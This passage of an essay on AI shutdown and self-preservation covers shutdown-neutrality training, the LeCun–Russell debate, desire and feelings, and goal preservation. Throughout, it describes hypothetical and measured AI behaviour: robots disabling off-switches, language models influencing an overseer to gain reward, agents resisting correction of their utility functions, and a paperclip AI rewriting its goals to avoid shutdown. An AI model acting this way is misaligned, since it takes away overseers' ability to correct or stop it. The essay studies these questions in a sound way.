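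The rule stops the agent from giving up anything for a longer life, but lets it accept one when it gives up nothing. If editing took no time, both acts would have a sum of 600, and the program might do either. If editing also made it slightly faster, it would edit. It might also create other agents, if that helped it at every possible length of its life. In a LessWrong discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, a later version of Cullen and colleagues' work, the reply to this worry was that POST alone doesn't guarantee that this won't happen. But exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and a neutral agent wouldn't give up anything to hide what it was doing and avoid an early shutdown, so people would probably notice.

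### Training for neutrality

Cullen and colleagues tested whether machine learning could produce agents that satisfy POST. They built small gridworlds, up to five squares by five, in which an agent moves around collecting coins of different values. Each world has a button that delays the agent's shutdown. In one example, the agent has two moves before shutdown, enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it presses the button, it gets a third move and can reach a coin worth 4.

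They counted an agent as lacking a preference between two lengths if it chose between them at random. To measure this, they used the entropy of its choices, a standard measure of unpredictability:

$$\text{neutrality} = -\sum_l \Pr(l)\,\log_2 \Pr(l).$$

With two possible lengths, an agent scores 1 if it chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one 90 per cent of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. They also measured *usefulness*, roughly the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. Taking the 2 on a short run or the 4 on a long run earns a perfect usefulness score.

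To train the agents, they had each one play 32 rounds in worlds that looked identical to it, without letting it remember its earlier choices. They reduced the reward for choosing a length it had already chosen often. In round *i*, a coin of value *c* gives a reward of

$$\lambda^{\,a-(i-1)/k}\;\frac{c}{m},$$

where *a* is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most it could collect at this length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1. Dividing by *m* makes the best short run worth as much as the best long run. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has pressed the button in each of the first four rounds. In the fifth, the best long run has a reward of 0.9² = 0.81, while the best short run has a reward of 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23. An agent that could remember would alternate. One that can't remember does best by choosing at random.

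Thornley, Roman and colleagues (*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, 2024) had already trained simple agents this way, each in a single gridworld. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 others, using two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of similar choices. For comparison, they trained agents with an ordinary reward equal to the value of the coins.

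| Agent | Reward in training | Usefulness in new worlds | Neutrality in new worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ordinary | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO | Neutral | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C | Ordinary | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C | Neutral | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Neutral | 1.000 | 0.966 |

The ordinary agents did better in the worlds they had trained on, but the neutral PPO and A2C agents did better in new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the neutral agents from relying too heavily on the details of their training worlds. The ordinary language model pressed the button and took the larger coin in all 1,000 tests. In a sample of its choices, the neutral model took the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times, and never chose a worse option of either length.

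Choosing at random in a gridworld does not show that a model would accept shutdown, so Cullen and colleagues gave the language models 100 prompts in which they could influence a human overseer. Influencing the overseer raised their expected reward but lowered the reward they could get at each trajectory length. The ordinary model did so 91 per cent of the time and the neutral model 47 per cent. An agent that fully satisfied Neutrality+ would never have done so, and 47 per cent is about what one would expect from a model that had only learned to choose between two options at random.

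The LessWrong version of *Towards shutdownable agents* has stronger evidence on this point. The researchers trained two larger language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to choose between histories whose lengths were certain. They then tested whether the models would pay to delay shutdown in gambles, which this training had not included. Qwen's average probability of paying fell from 0.62 before training to 0.30 after it, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. If training had only made the choices more random, Llama's figure would have risen towards 0.5. The share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice fell from more than half to less than 1 per cent for both models. However, Llama learned a slightly different rule from the intended one, since it also became reluctant to delay shutdown when doing so would have helped it at every length.

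These are small models making choices about points, and Cullen and colleagues describe their results as early evidence. Neither model had much to gain by resisting shutdown, and neither had a complicated plan that shutdown would interrupt.

### The price of neutrality

Thorstad's other criticism is that neutral agents perform badly when more time would help. In the gridworld with coins worth 2 and 4, an agent that always presses the button collects a value of 4, while a neutral agent collects 3 on average. If the distant coin were worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51. The loss has no upper limit, yet the neutral agent would still have a perfect usefulness score, because each run is scored only against other runs of the same length.

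Thorstad compares this reasoning with a bad argument for not paying your taxes, which is that you would be better off having kept the money whether or not you go to jail. The argument leaves out that not paying makes jail more likely. A neutral agent similarly does the best it can for each length of life, and ignores how its choices affect how long it will live. Thorstad thinks this is a serious drawback, especially if the danger that justifies it rests on the assumptions he rejects.

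Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure departs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They reply that an agent can maximise the total value of its coins in that gridworld only if it always chooses, and so prefers, the longer run, and that this kind of preference could lead a more capable agent to resist shutdown. They also rely on Thornley's argument that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense. The gridworld is unusual because the agent can choose exactly when it will be shut down. In most real work, several shutdown times remain possible whatever the agent does. A neutral agent then doesn't need to pick a run length at random, and does as well as it can for each possible shutdown time.

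The cataloguing program shows the limits of this reply. If it follows Neutrality+, it describes photographs at full speed until somebody stops it, and an employer would have little to complain about. But suppose its software licence will probably expire at six, and renewing it would take as long as describing 10 photographs. The numbers are the same as in the choice about editing the schedule, so the program won't renew the licence, even though its operators would be glad if it did. They would have to renew it themselves. The extra running time gives the agent no reason to treat welcome ways of staying on differently from unwelcome ones.

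How much this matters depends on how often useful work requires an agent to preserve itself, which Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested. They present POST as a safeguard in case agents learn the wrong goals. They also suggest that it may be easier to train than full agreement with human preferences, because a trainer can easily see which length an agent has chosen. This is plausible, but so far they have tested it only where the choice of length was explicit.

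### Is the neutral agent still rational?

An agent that wants coins can pass up the larger coin half the time and still be taking the best means to its end. It would be failing to do so if its end were to have as many coins as possible, however long that took. But the neutral agent ranks totals only among histories of the same length, and it never chooses a total that it ranks below another available one. Anyone who objects that its choice is instrumentally irrational is assuming that it compares short and long histories, which Thornley proposes to train it not to do. Completeness may be a requirement of rationality, but that would have to be shown separately, because it doesn't follow from the idea of choosing means to ends.

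An agent can reason well about means and still want its own shutdown, or treat a human's attempt to shut it down as evidence that it is about to make a mistake. Whether it prefers to survive also depends on what it wants, what it would infer from such an attempt, and whether it compares longer and shorter lives at all.

Ordinary training may still make the missing assumptions true. Cullen and colleagues rewarded the ordinary language model for coins and never asked it to value a longer run, but it pressed the button every time.

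## What would feelings add?

An animal runs from a predator because it is frightened, not because it has worked out what it would lose by being eaten. Natural selection favoured animals that felt this fear. Sceptics about self-protecting machines often argue that evolution gave animals their wish to survive, and that machines, which didn't evolve, will lack that wish unless somebody builds it in.

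In September 2019, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, argued in *Scientific American*'s *Don't Fear the Terminator* that intelligence, the ability to acquire and use knowledge in pursuit of a goal, provides the means to the goal but not the goal itself. In their account, natural selection hardwired survival as an instinct in organisms, but AI systems never went through that process, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

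Much of Zador and LeCun's evidence is about domination rather than survival. Orangutans are highly intelligent, but the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate in groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight. Zador and LeCun suggest that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. But an orangutan that doesn't seek dominance still avoids tigers, so these examples provide little evidence about self-preservation.

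Their opponents also accept the main premise. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals in much the same way, and Omohundro never gave his chess robot a survival instinct. The two sides disagree about whether a machine with some goal other than survival would protect itself anyway.

### The exchange with Russell

LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the argument that followed in the comments. Russell replied with a version of his coffee robot example. The robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee, a human has some chance of switching it off, and it has a button that switches off the human. Russell claimed that the robot will press the button however small that chance is, even without hatred, built-in emotions or a survival instinct.

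"However small" is right only if pressing the button has no downside for the robot. This doesn't affect Russell's point about emotions, because a robot that calculates that the button is worth pressing still feels nothing.

LeCun answered that "once the robot has brought you coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears." He also thought that giving a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards would be very stupid, like building a car without brakes. Zador agreed that killing the human solves Russell's problem, but only in the way that 642 and −638 solve *X* + *Y* = 4. He argued that a robot with limited powers would risk retaliation, while an all-powerful one could put a forcefield around its off-switch instead. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Zador's example also supports Russell's view that a robot doesn't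 need feelings to protect itself, since the robot with the forcefield has none.

Both sides made concessions. LeCun's reply about the coffee implies that the robot has a reason to protect itself until it delivers the cup, although nobody programmed one in. He agreed that good objectives are hard to design and that nobody can foresee every effect of a fixed set of incentives. Russell had once told Vanity Fair that "any goal whatsoever" gives a machine a reason to preserve itself, but here he criticised systems that optimise a fixed, known objective and proposed that people stop building them that way. He also granted that Facebook had replaced a bad objective, though he took the episode as proof that capable people choose bad objectives.

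By then LeCun had largely accepted Russell's reasoning that a machine does not need feelings to resist shutdown, and they were mostly arguing about the separate question of whether safeguards would work.

LeCun also claimed that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives do. This is often true of people. Someone who wants a holiday can forget to renew their passport, but they won't forget that they are hungry. An expected-utility maximiser doesn't have this weakness, because it weighs survival by how much it contributes to its final goal.

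### Later versions of the dispute

The philosopher Maarten Boudry restates the sceptics' case in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, published by Human Progress. He argues that evolved creatures have goals that persist across situations, above all staying alive, while a chess program's goal covers only one game or even one move. No chess engine resists when someone unplugs it just before checkmate. Boudry accepts that machines might come to resist shutdown if people let them compete and reproduce under natural selection.

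The chess engine is weak evidence that self-preservation requires feelings, because its model of the world contains only a chessboard. It can't foresee being unplugged or act to prevent it, and the argument for self-preservation assumes an agent that can do both. Omohundro's robot can do both without having feelings.

Boudry also proposes that designers tell an AI to pursue its goal only while it is running, and set its reward to zero if it ever resists shutdown. The first instruction amounts to a conditional desire, in Williams's sense. The zero reward may not be enough to prevent resistance, because an agent about to be shut down may already expect no further reward. Even a small chance that its resistance would go unnoticed could then make resisting worthwhile. The penalty has to leave the agent worse off than accepting shutdown would, for example by also cancelling rewards it has already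 earned.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, takes the other side. He has said of AI systems, "They want to survive like we do." Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports that when its writer asked him whether the chatbot Claude has a survival instinct, he gave an argument about agents that can create subgoals. That argument may support the claim that AI systems want to survive, but it doesn't support "like we do", since most people don't want to live only because they have a job to finish.

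### Can an agent want something without feeling anything?

Russell assumes in his reply that a robot can have a goal without feelings. Some philosophers would deny this, because they think wanting something consists in being disposed to feel pleasure about it.

The most widely held theory of desire doesn't mention feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a common version, on which to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions you believe are likely to bring it about. Pettit's *Desire* (1998) explains that an account of this kind identifies desire by how it works with belief to produce action. The cataloguing program does what it calculates will complete the catalogue, so on this theory it wants a complete catalogue.

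The theory may count some dispositions as desires when they aren't. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will cause a double fault may be disposed to serve that way, but she doesn't want to double-fault. The theory may also exclude some real desires, such as a person's wish never to have been born, which no action could bring about.

Pleasure-based theories avoid the second problem by defining desire in terms of feeling. On a simple version, you desire something if you are disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it doesn't. The philosopher Galen Strawson supports this with the "Weather Watchers", imaginary creatures that care intensely about the weather but can't act. They seem to want sunshine even though they aren't disposed to do anything about it.

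In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies prefers the view that desiring something means being disposed to take pleasure in it when you imagine it. He uses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who has an urge to turn on every radio he sees. The man doesn't want to hear music or the news, and he takes no pleasure in the thought of a radio being on. Smithies thinks the man is motivated to turn the radios on but has no reason to, and so doesn't really desire to.

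The cataloguing program looks a lot like this man. If Smithies is right, it doesn't desire a complete catalogue and has no justifying reason to produce one. It would then have no justifying reason to stay on either, because on his view an instrumental desire gets its justification from the desire it serves.

But Smithies' theory doesn't imply that the program would let its operators switch it off. He allows for motivation without desire. For example, a man might walk a long way in the hot sun to buy beer without wanting to walk, and someone might do their duty only because they believe it is right. The pleasure-based theory affects whether we should say that the program "desires" to keep running, and whether anything justifies it in doing so. It leaves open whether the program ranks running above being off and acts on that ranking, which is all a preference requires in the sense used here.

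### Vulcans

Even if "desire" is only a label, an agent might still need feelings for its goals to move it to act. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers quotes Kant's suggestion that rational beings who couldn't feel pleasure or displeasure would understand everything but wouldn't be moved by any of it.

Chalmers disagrees, giving the example of "philosophical Vulcans", conscious beings who perceive, think and act but have no capacity for pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. (The Vulcans in Star Trek do have emotions, but control them.) He thinks philosophical Vulcans could still have goals, such as advancing science or helping the people around them, because they could judge these things important and act accordingly.

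A Vulcan lacks more than physical pain and pleasure. As Smithies points out in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, an injured motorcyclist under a strong anaesthetic can still be pleased to have survived, but a Vulcan can't be pleased about surviving or anything else. It also can't feel a craving for success or a dread of failure, since Smithies counts those as pleasant or unpleasant feelings too.

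No known human is a Vulcan, though a Scottish woman named Jo Cameron comes close to meeting half of the definition. She feels no physical pain and little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but she has plenty of positive feelings. Experiments on rats offer more direct evidence that motivation and pleasure are separate. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that rats with raised levels of dopamine run faster towards sugary food, but don't lick their lips any more often when they eat it. Rats with depleted dopamine still show the usual signs of pleasure if someone feeds them sugar, but show little interest in food and may starve to death if left alone.

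The capacity for pleasure isn't enough to keep these rats alive without motivation. All the rats could presumably feel something, so the experiments don't show that a creature with *no* capacity for feeling could be motivated. Chalmers infers that such a creature is possible in principle, which seems reasonable. A program that computes the value of each act and then performs the best one doesn't need a feeling to get from goal to action.

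A Vulcan scientist who noticed that her laboratory's air supply was failing would feel no panic, but if she wanted to finish an experiment, she would repair the supply because she couldn't finish if she suffocated. If a colleague were certain to finish the experiment equally well, she would lose that reason, though she might have others. Chalmers allows that Vulcans may be motivated by self-interest, so a Vulcan could value her own survival for its own sake without feeling anything about it.

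Vulcans differ from purely calculative agents in two ways. They are conscious, which a program may not be, although Chalmers grants for the sake of argument that beings without consciousness can also have unfelt desires. Vulcans also pursue their goals because they judge them worthwhile, whereas the cataloguing program pursues the goal its designers gave it without judging whether catalogues matter.

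### Feelings and priorities

Feelings might have a more practical use in helping an agent decide between its goals. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argued for this in *Descartes' Error* (1994). He had studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Their intelligence was normal, but they had little emotional response to their choices and often made disastrous decisions. One patient spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against two possible dates for his next appointment. When Damasio suggested one, the patient accepted it at once.

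Damasio's explanation is the *somatic marker hypothesis*. When a choice turns out well or badly, the brain associates it with the bodily state that followed, such as a tightening of the stomach. When the person later considers a similar choice, the body or the brain partly recreates that state. This marks the option as good or bad, so the person can reject many options before reasoning about them in detail.

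Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) tested such patients with what became known as the Iowa gambling task. Players start with $2,000 of play money and turn over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. They win money on every card, but some cards also carry a loss. Nobody tells the players how the decks differ.

| Deck | Win per card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
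| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, while the patients went on preferring A and B. In 1997 the researchers repeated the task with ten healthy players and six patients, measured how much they sweated, and regularly asked what they knew about the game. The healthy players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat when about to choose from them, before they could say which decks were bad. The patients never sweated in anticipation. Three of them worked out which decks were bad and still chose from them.

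In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) challenged the claim that bodily signals guide players before they know what to do. They gave the task to healthy players but asked much more detailed questions. Players who chose well could nearly always report enough about the decks to explain their choices. If they already knew which decks were better, there was no need to suppose an unconscious bodily signal was steering them.

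Maia and McClelland also suggested that the patients may have done badly because they had trouble abandoning an early preference. The bad decks look better at first, since deck B wins $100 a card and has no loss until the ninth card. Fellows and Farah (2005) later rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, and patients with this kind of damage then did about as well as healthy players.

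An agent without feelings could handle the Iowa task by tracking the average payoff of each deck. Deck B would mislead it too, with an average of +$100 after eight cards. After the ninth, the average would fall to about −$39, and the agent would have good reason to switch. If its estimates determined its choices, it also wouldn't keep choosing decks it knew were bad, as the three patients did.

Feelings may still be useful to people. Carruthers argues in *Pleasure and Desire* that pleasure and displeasure play a part in nearly all human decision-making. When a person imagines an option, the brain responds with some pleasure or displeasure, which contributes to an estimate of the option's expected value. But Carruthers also thinks that pleasure can be unconscious, as when the gut sends the brain signals about sugar and fat. If so, the useful part of the process is a signal that carries information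 about value, and a machine could have such a signal without feeling it. A chess engine already uses quick numerical scores to discard bad lines of play. If Damasio is right, feelings help people discard bad options in a similar way, but that isn't evidence that a machine needs feelings to set priorities.

### Agents with set points

Living things also have to keep internal conditions such as temperature, water and blood sugar within certain limits, a process called *homeostasis*. Some researchers use this as a model for artificial agents. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define an agent's *drive*, *D*, as a measure of how far its internal variables are from their ideal values, or *set points*. Its reward at each step is the amount by which its drive falls:

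$$r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}.$$

Food is rewarding to a hungry animal because it brings the animal closer to its set point, and unrewarding to one that has already eaten too much. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D_{t+1}.$$

The agent can't change $D_0$, its drive at the start, so with γ below 1 it gets the most reward by keeping its drive as low as possible after that. Keramati and Gutkin use this result to argue that seeking reward and keeping the body stable are the same task.

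Suppose a robot's only internal variable is its battery level, with a set point of 80 per cent, and its drive is the number of percentage points between the level and the set point. The robot starts at 80, uses 10 points in one step of work, recharges in the next, and repeats this forever. Its rewards are −10, +10, −10, +10 and so on. With a discount factor of 0.9, they add up to about −5.3. The value of shutdown depends on how the designers score it.

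| How the designers score being off | Value of running | Value of being off | The robot prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an empty battery forever | −5.3 | −80 | Running |
| As the end of all rewards | −5.3 | 0 | Being off |

Under the first scoring rule, the robot will try very hard to stay on, because being off is as far as it can get from its set point. Under the second, it has a reason to switch itself off, like Martin and colleagues' agent with negative rewards. It starts at its ideal battery level, so it can only move away from that level and come back, and switching off avoids this.

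Survival is part of the goal for the robot that prefers running. Its designers decided that the battery level matters, and that an empty battery still counts as a failure when nobody is there to use the robot. The robot can calculate how to stay charged, but that calculation doesn't explain why being off should count as a failure. The coffee robot looks after its battery only so that it can fetch coffee.

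Homeostasis doesn't have to involve feelings. Keramati and Gutkin's equations work the same way whether or not a robot finds an empty battery unpleasant. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) propose robots with soft, vulnerable bodies full of sensors, which would have to regulate their own condition to keep working. They suggest that such machines might acquire something like feelings, and with them their own source of motivation. This is a research proposal, and even if a robot regulated its condition successfully, that wouldn't by itself prove that it felt anything.

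If designers built such a robot, they would give it the concern for its own condition that Zador and LeCun expect machines to lack. It could then have a reason to resist shutdown even when it had no work to do.

### Fear of ending

Comparing two versions of the cataloguing program shows what fear would change. The first cares only about the catalogue. The second also fears being switched off, strongly enough to affect its choices.

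| Situation | Does the first program have a reason to stay on? | Does the second? |
|---|---|---|
| 400 photographs remain | Yes | Yes, a stronger one |
| A duplicate will certainly finish the job | No | Yes |
| The catalogue is complete | No | Yes |
| The operators will keep it running, but only to sort invoices | Not for the sake of the catalogue | Yes |

The two programs differ once survival no longer helps the catalogue. LeCun is right that the first program then loses its reason to stay on, and the second program illustrates what he and Zador mean by a survival instinct.

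Feelings aren't the only way to produce the behavior in the second column, though. A program with survival as a final goal, such as the one Altman defined, would behave in much the same way, and so would a self-interested Vulcan. In animals, fear explains how survival came to matter for its own sake without anyone deciding that it should. In a machine, designers could write the same priority into a utility function, or training could produce it by accident.

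Feelings can also count against survival. A machine that suffered whenever it was running, and expected never to stop suffering, could have a strong reason to want to be off. Whether a machine with feelings wanted to go on existing would depend on what it felt and what else it wanted.

An unfeeling machine's reason to survive may also last a very long time. A program that calculates digits of pi doesn't fear being switched off, but its task never ends, so its operators can't wait for it to finish to make switching it off safe.

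## Is there more to rationality than calculating means?

The cataloguing program works out how to complete a catalogue, but doesn't evaluate whether the catalogue is worth completing. The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought human reason has the same limit. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he called reason the slave of the passions, meaning that we can use it to learn what is true and how to get what we want, but can't acquire wants through reason alone.

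Hume thought that reason can criticise a passion only if the passion rests on a mistake, such as a false belief that something exists or that a means will work. For example, he wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger, or to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger slight uneasiness.

A person who chose ruin for such a small benefit would have very strange passions, but on Hume's view they would have reasoned correctly. So would someone who let the world burn to live for one more minute. If Hume is right, calculation alone favours neither existence nor non-existence. The axioms of expected utility theory are also compatible with any utility for being off.

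The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "Humean" for the thesis that instrumental rationality is the only kind of practical rationality. People may well be capable of other kinds, but a purely calculative agent, by definition, has only this one. Its ranking of outcomes sets its ends, as the passions do in Hume's account, but without any feeling.

### What the means-end requirement demands

Suppose you intend to achieve some end and believe that you will achieve it only if you intend to take certain means, but you don't intend to take those means. Most philosophers agree that you are violating some requirement of rationality, but they disagree about what that requirement is.

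On a *narrow-scope* reading, if you intend an end and believe that a means is necessary for it, you are required to intend the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that makes this hard to accept. A ruler intends to stay in power and believes he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If rational requirements tell us what we ought to do, the narrow-scope reading implies that he ought to intend the murder.

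On a *wide-scope* reading, the ruler need only avoid the inconsistent combination. He can do so by intending the murder, giving up his intention to stay in power, or revising his belief that the murder is necessary. This reading explains why his ambition doesn't oblige him to kill anyone, though philosophers have raised several objections to it.

Similarly, if the cataloguing program intends to complete the catalogue and believes that it must intend to run past six to do so, it can plan to keep running, give up the catalogue, or revise its belief if the evidence supports that. None of this amounts to a requirement to survive, since even the narrow-scope reading requires the program to plan to keep running only because it has this end and this belief.

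The requirement also applies less often than one might expect, because it covers only necessary means. Someone who intends to go to Alaska needn't intend to fly there if they could go by sea. Likewise, the program needn't intend to edit the maintenance schedule if it could ask the operators for more time. The intention must also be necessary *now*. A new doctoral student can wait several years before forming an intention to submit the final paperwork, and a program that could edit the schedule at 5:55 needn't already intend to do so at 4:00.

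Means that are sufficient but not necessary raise a different problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the philosopher John Broome's example of a hungry man who could end his hunger pangs by eating a sandwich or by killing himself. Some philosophers deny that his hunger gives him any reason to kill himself. Others think it does, but that the reason is so heavily outweighed that it sounds absurd to mention it. If the second group is right, a goal of avoiding something can give an agent a reason to stop existing, just as a goal of producing something can give it a reason to survive.

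### Helpful compared with what?

Bostrom claims only that survival makes most goals more likely to be achieved, not that it is necessary for them. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means to make a goal more likely to be achieved. He is criticising Bostrom's claim that almost any superintelligent agent would have a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources, but the same question arises about survival.

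On the usual view, an act promotes a goal if it raises the probability of success above some baseline. The right baseline is hard to find. One candidate is the probability of success if the agent does nothing. Sharadin imagines a job applicant, Artie, who will get the job unless he does something to annoy the department, such as asking about his application. Doing nothing gets him the job, but on this baseline it doesn't promote his goal, because it leaves his chances equal to the baseline.

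Another possible baseline is the probability of success just before the agent acts. Suppose Artie now wants tenure. He has an 88 per cent chance of publishing regularly, which would give him a 95 per cent chance of tenure; a 10 per cent chance of publishing occasionally, which would give him a 75 per cent chance; and a 2 per cent chance of publishing nothing, in which case he would almost certainly fail. His overall chance of tenure is about 91 per cent. Publishing occasionally would lower that to 75 per cent, so by this baseline publishing occasionally works against his goal, even though it is far better than publishing nothing.

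Sharadin's solution is that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with some other act. Publishing occasionally promotes tenure compared with not publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. The claim that acquiring resources promotes almost any goal is then incomplete until we know what the alternative is. Sharadin argues that this undermines the case that almost any superintelligent agent would have a reason to acquire resources without limit.

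The coffee robot shows how this applies to survival. It has a 66 per cent chance of getting its owner a coffee if it leaves its off-switch alone, 80 per cent if it disables the switch, and 85 per cent if it phones the café. Disabling the switch therefore promotes the robot's goal compared with leaving the switch alone, but not compared with phoning.

This weakens the argument for survival less than one might expect, because an agent that maximises expected utility compares all its options anyway. But it shows that "survival promotes almost any goal" is too vague to predict what an agent will do unless we know the alternative.

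### Dropping the goal instead

The wide-scope requirement lets an agent give up its end, but it leaves open whether an agent that still wants the end could reasonably do so. Omohundro and Bostrom expect agents to protect their goals, because an agent whose goals will change is less likely to achieve its current ones.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They argue that an agent that abandons its goal isn't instrumentally irrational at any time, because it never fails to take the means to a goal it has. Before it abandons the goal, it hasn't yet failed to achieve it, and afterwards the goal is no longer its own.

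In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic simplified one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She knows this, but doesn't press the button. On the first day she paints as planned, and on the second she no longer wants the wall to be blue. According to Southan and colleagues, she is not instrumentally irrational on either day.

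Their argument is meant only to show that an agent doesn't break any rule of instrumental rationality by dropping its goal. Southan told readers that keeping a goal usually does make an agent more likely to achieve it, and that the argument doesn't predict what any AI will do.

The critic replied that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she presses the button. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to leave yourself without the means you will later need to achieve your end. But they make an exception where the missing means is the goal itself, because by the time the agent fails to achieve the goal, it no longer has that goal.

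The critic answered that instrumental irrationality is a failure to take the necessary means, not a failure to achieve the goal. This seems right. Someone who takes every sensible step but fails through bad luck is not irrational, and it is possible to succeed by accident without taking any.

Southan and colleagues' exception makes more sense for goals that depend on the agent continuing to have them. If you plan to have a curry tonight but no longer feel like it by the evening, you lose nothing by eating something else. Southan suggested to one reader that an agent could judge the future by its present goal, but ignore whether that goal fails in any future where the agent no longer has it. This resembles Williams's conditional desires, with "if I still want it" in place of "if I am alive". An agent with only such goals could drop them freely. But if Marian wants the wall to be blue whether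 or not she still cares tomorrow, she has a reason to press the button today.

### Which goal judges the change?

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out mathematically how agents would treat changes to their goals. They imagined agents that can rewrite their utility functions at any step, and compared three ways such an agent could evaluate the future.

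A *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then. A *realistic* agent judges the whole future by the utility function it has now, and predicts how changing that function would change its behaviour. At step *t*, they maximise

$$\text{hedonistic: } \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\right] \qquad \text{realistic: } \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\right],$$

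where $h_k$ is everything that has happened up to step *k*, $u_t$ is the agent's present utility function, and $u_{k+1}$ is the one it will have after step *k*. An *ignorant* agent also uses its present utility function, but doesn't realise that changing the function would affect what it does later.

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a program. It finds a bug that lets it type a command to change its utility function so that every situation gets the maximum score of 1. Suppose it currently averages 0.5 a step, and would play so badly after the change that its original utility function would give it 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, it evaluates its options as follows.

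| Agent | Keep the goal | Change the goal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 0 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove that giving itself the maximum score is always an optimal policy for a hedonistic agent. An ignorant agent is indifferent to changes to itself, so it might damage itself by accident. A realistic agent makes only changes that leave it acting optimally by its original utility function. It also resists its designers' attempts to correct that function, which is a serious problem if they wrote it incorrectly.

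These theorems don't refute Southan and colleagues' argument, because they show what each kind of agent does, not which kind instrumental rationality requires. Southan told readers that the argument is not about hedonistic agents and doesn't assume that an agent gains anything by abandoning its goal. But the theorems do show what Omohundro's prediction assumes. An agent will protect its goal if it can foresee the effects of changing it and judges those effects by its current goal. Gallow makes the same assumption when he gives an agent with random desires a 2/3 chance of keeping them.

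The natural assumption is that an expected-utility maximiser whose goal is about the world judges possible futures by its present goal. When the cataloguing program evaluates a future in which it sorts invoices, its criterion is how many photographs will have descriptions, not how satisfied it will be with the invoices. Designers could build an agent that evaluates the future differently, but that agent would have a different kind of goal.

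### Changing a goal in order to serve it

An agent's present goal can sometimes give it reason to change that goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but they would expect it to break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it rewrites its utility function to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips.

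Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers leave the AI running if it keeps its original goal, and that it would then make 1,000 paperclips. If it visibly changes its goal, the chance rises to 90 per cent, but it would make only 500. Keeping the goal produces 100 paperclips on average and changing it produces 450, so the AI would serve its original goal better by changing it.

Miller and colleagues think that in most cases of this kind, the agent will expect the change to serve its old goal, care how others will treat it, and have goals that others can at least partly observe. If the programmers couldn't tell whether the AI had changed its goal, the change would not affect whether they switched it off.

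This doesn't contradict Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents, because the theorem assumes that what the agent observes next doesn't depend on whether it has modified itself. In the paperclip story, it does depend on that, because the programmers respond to the new code by leaving the AI on.

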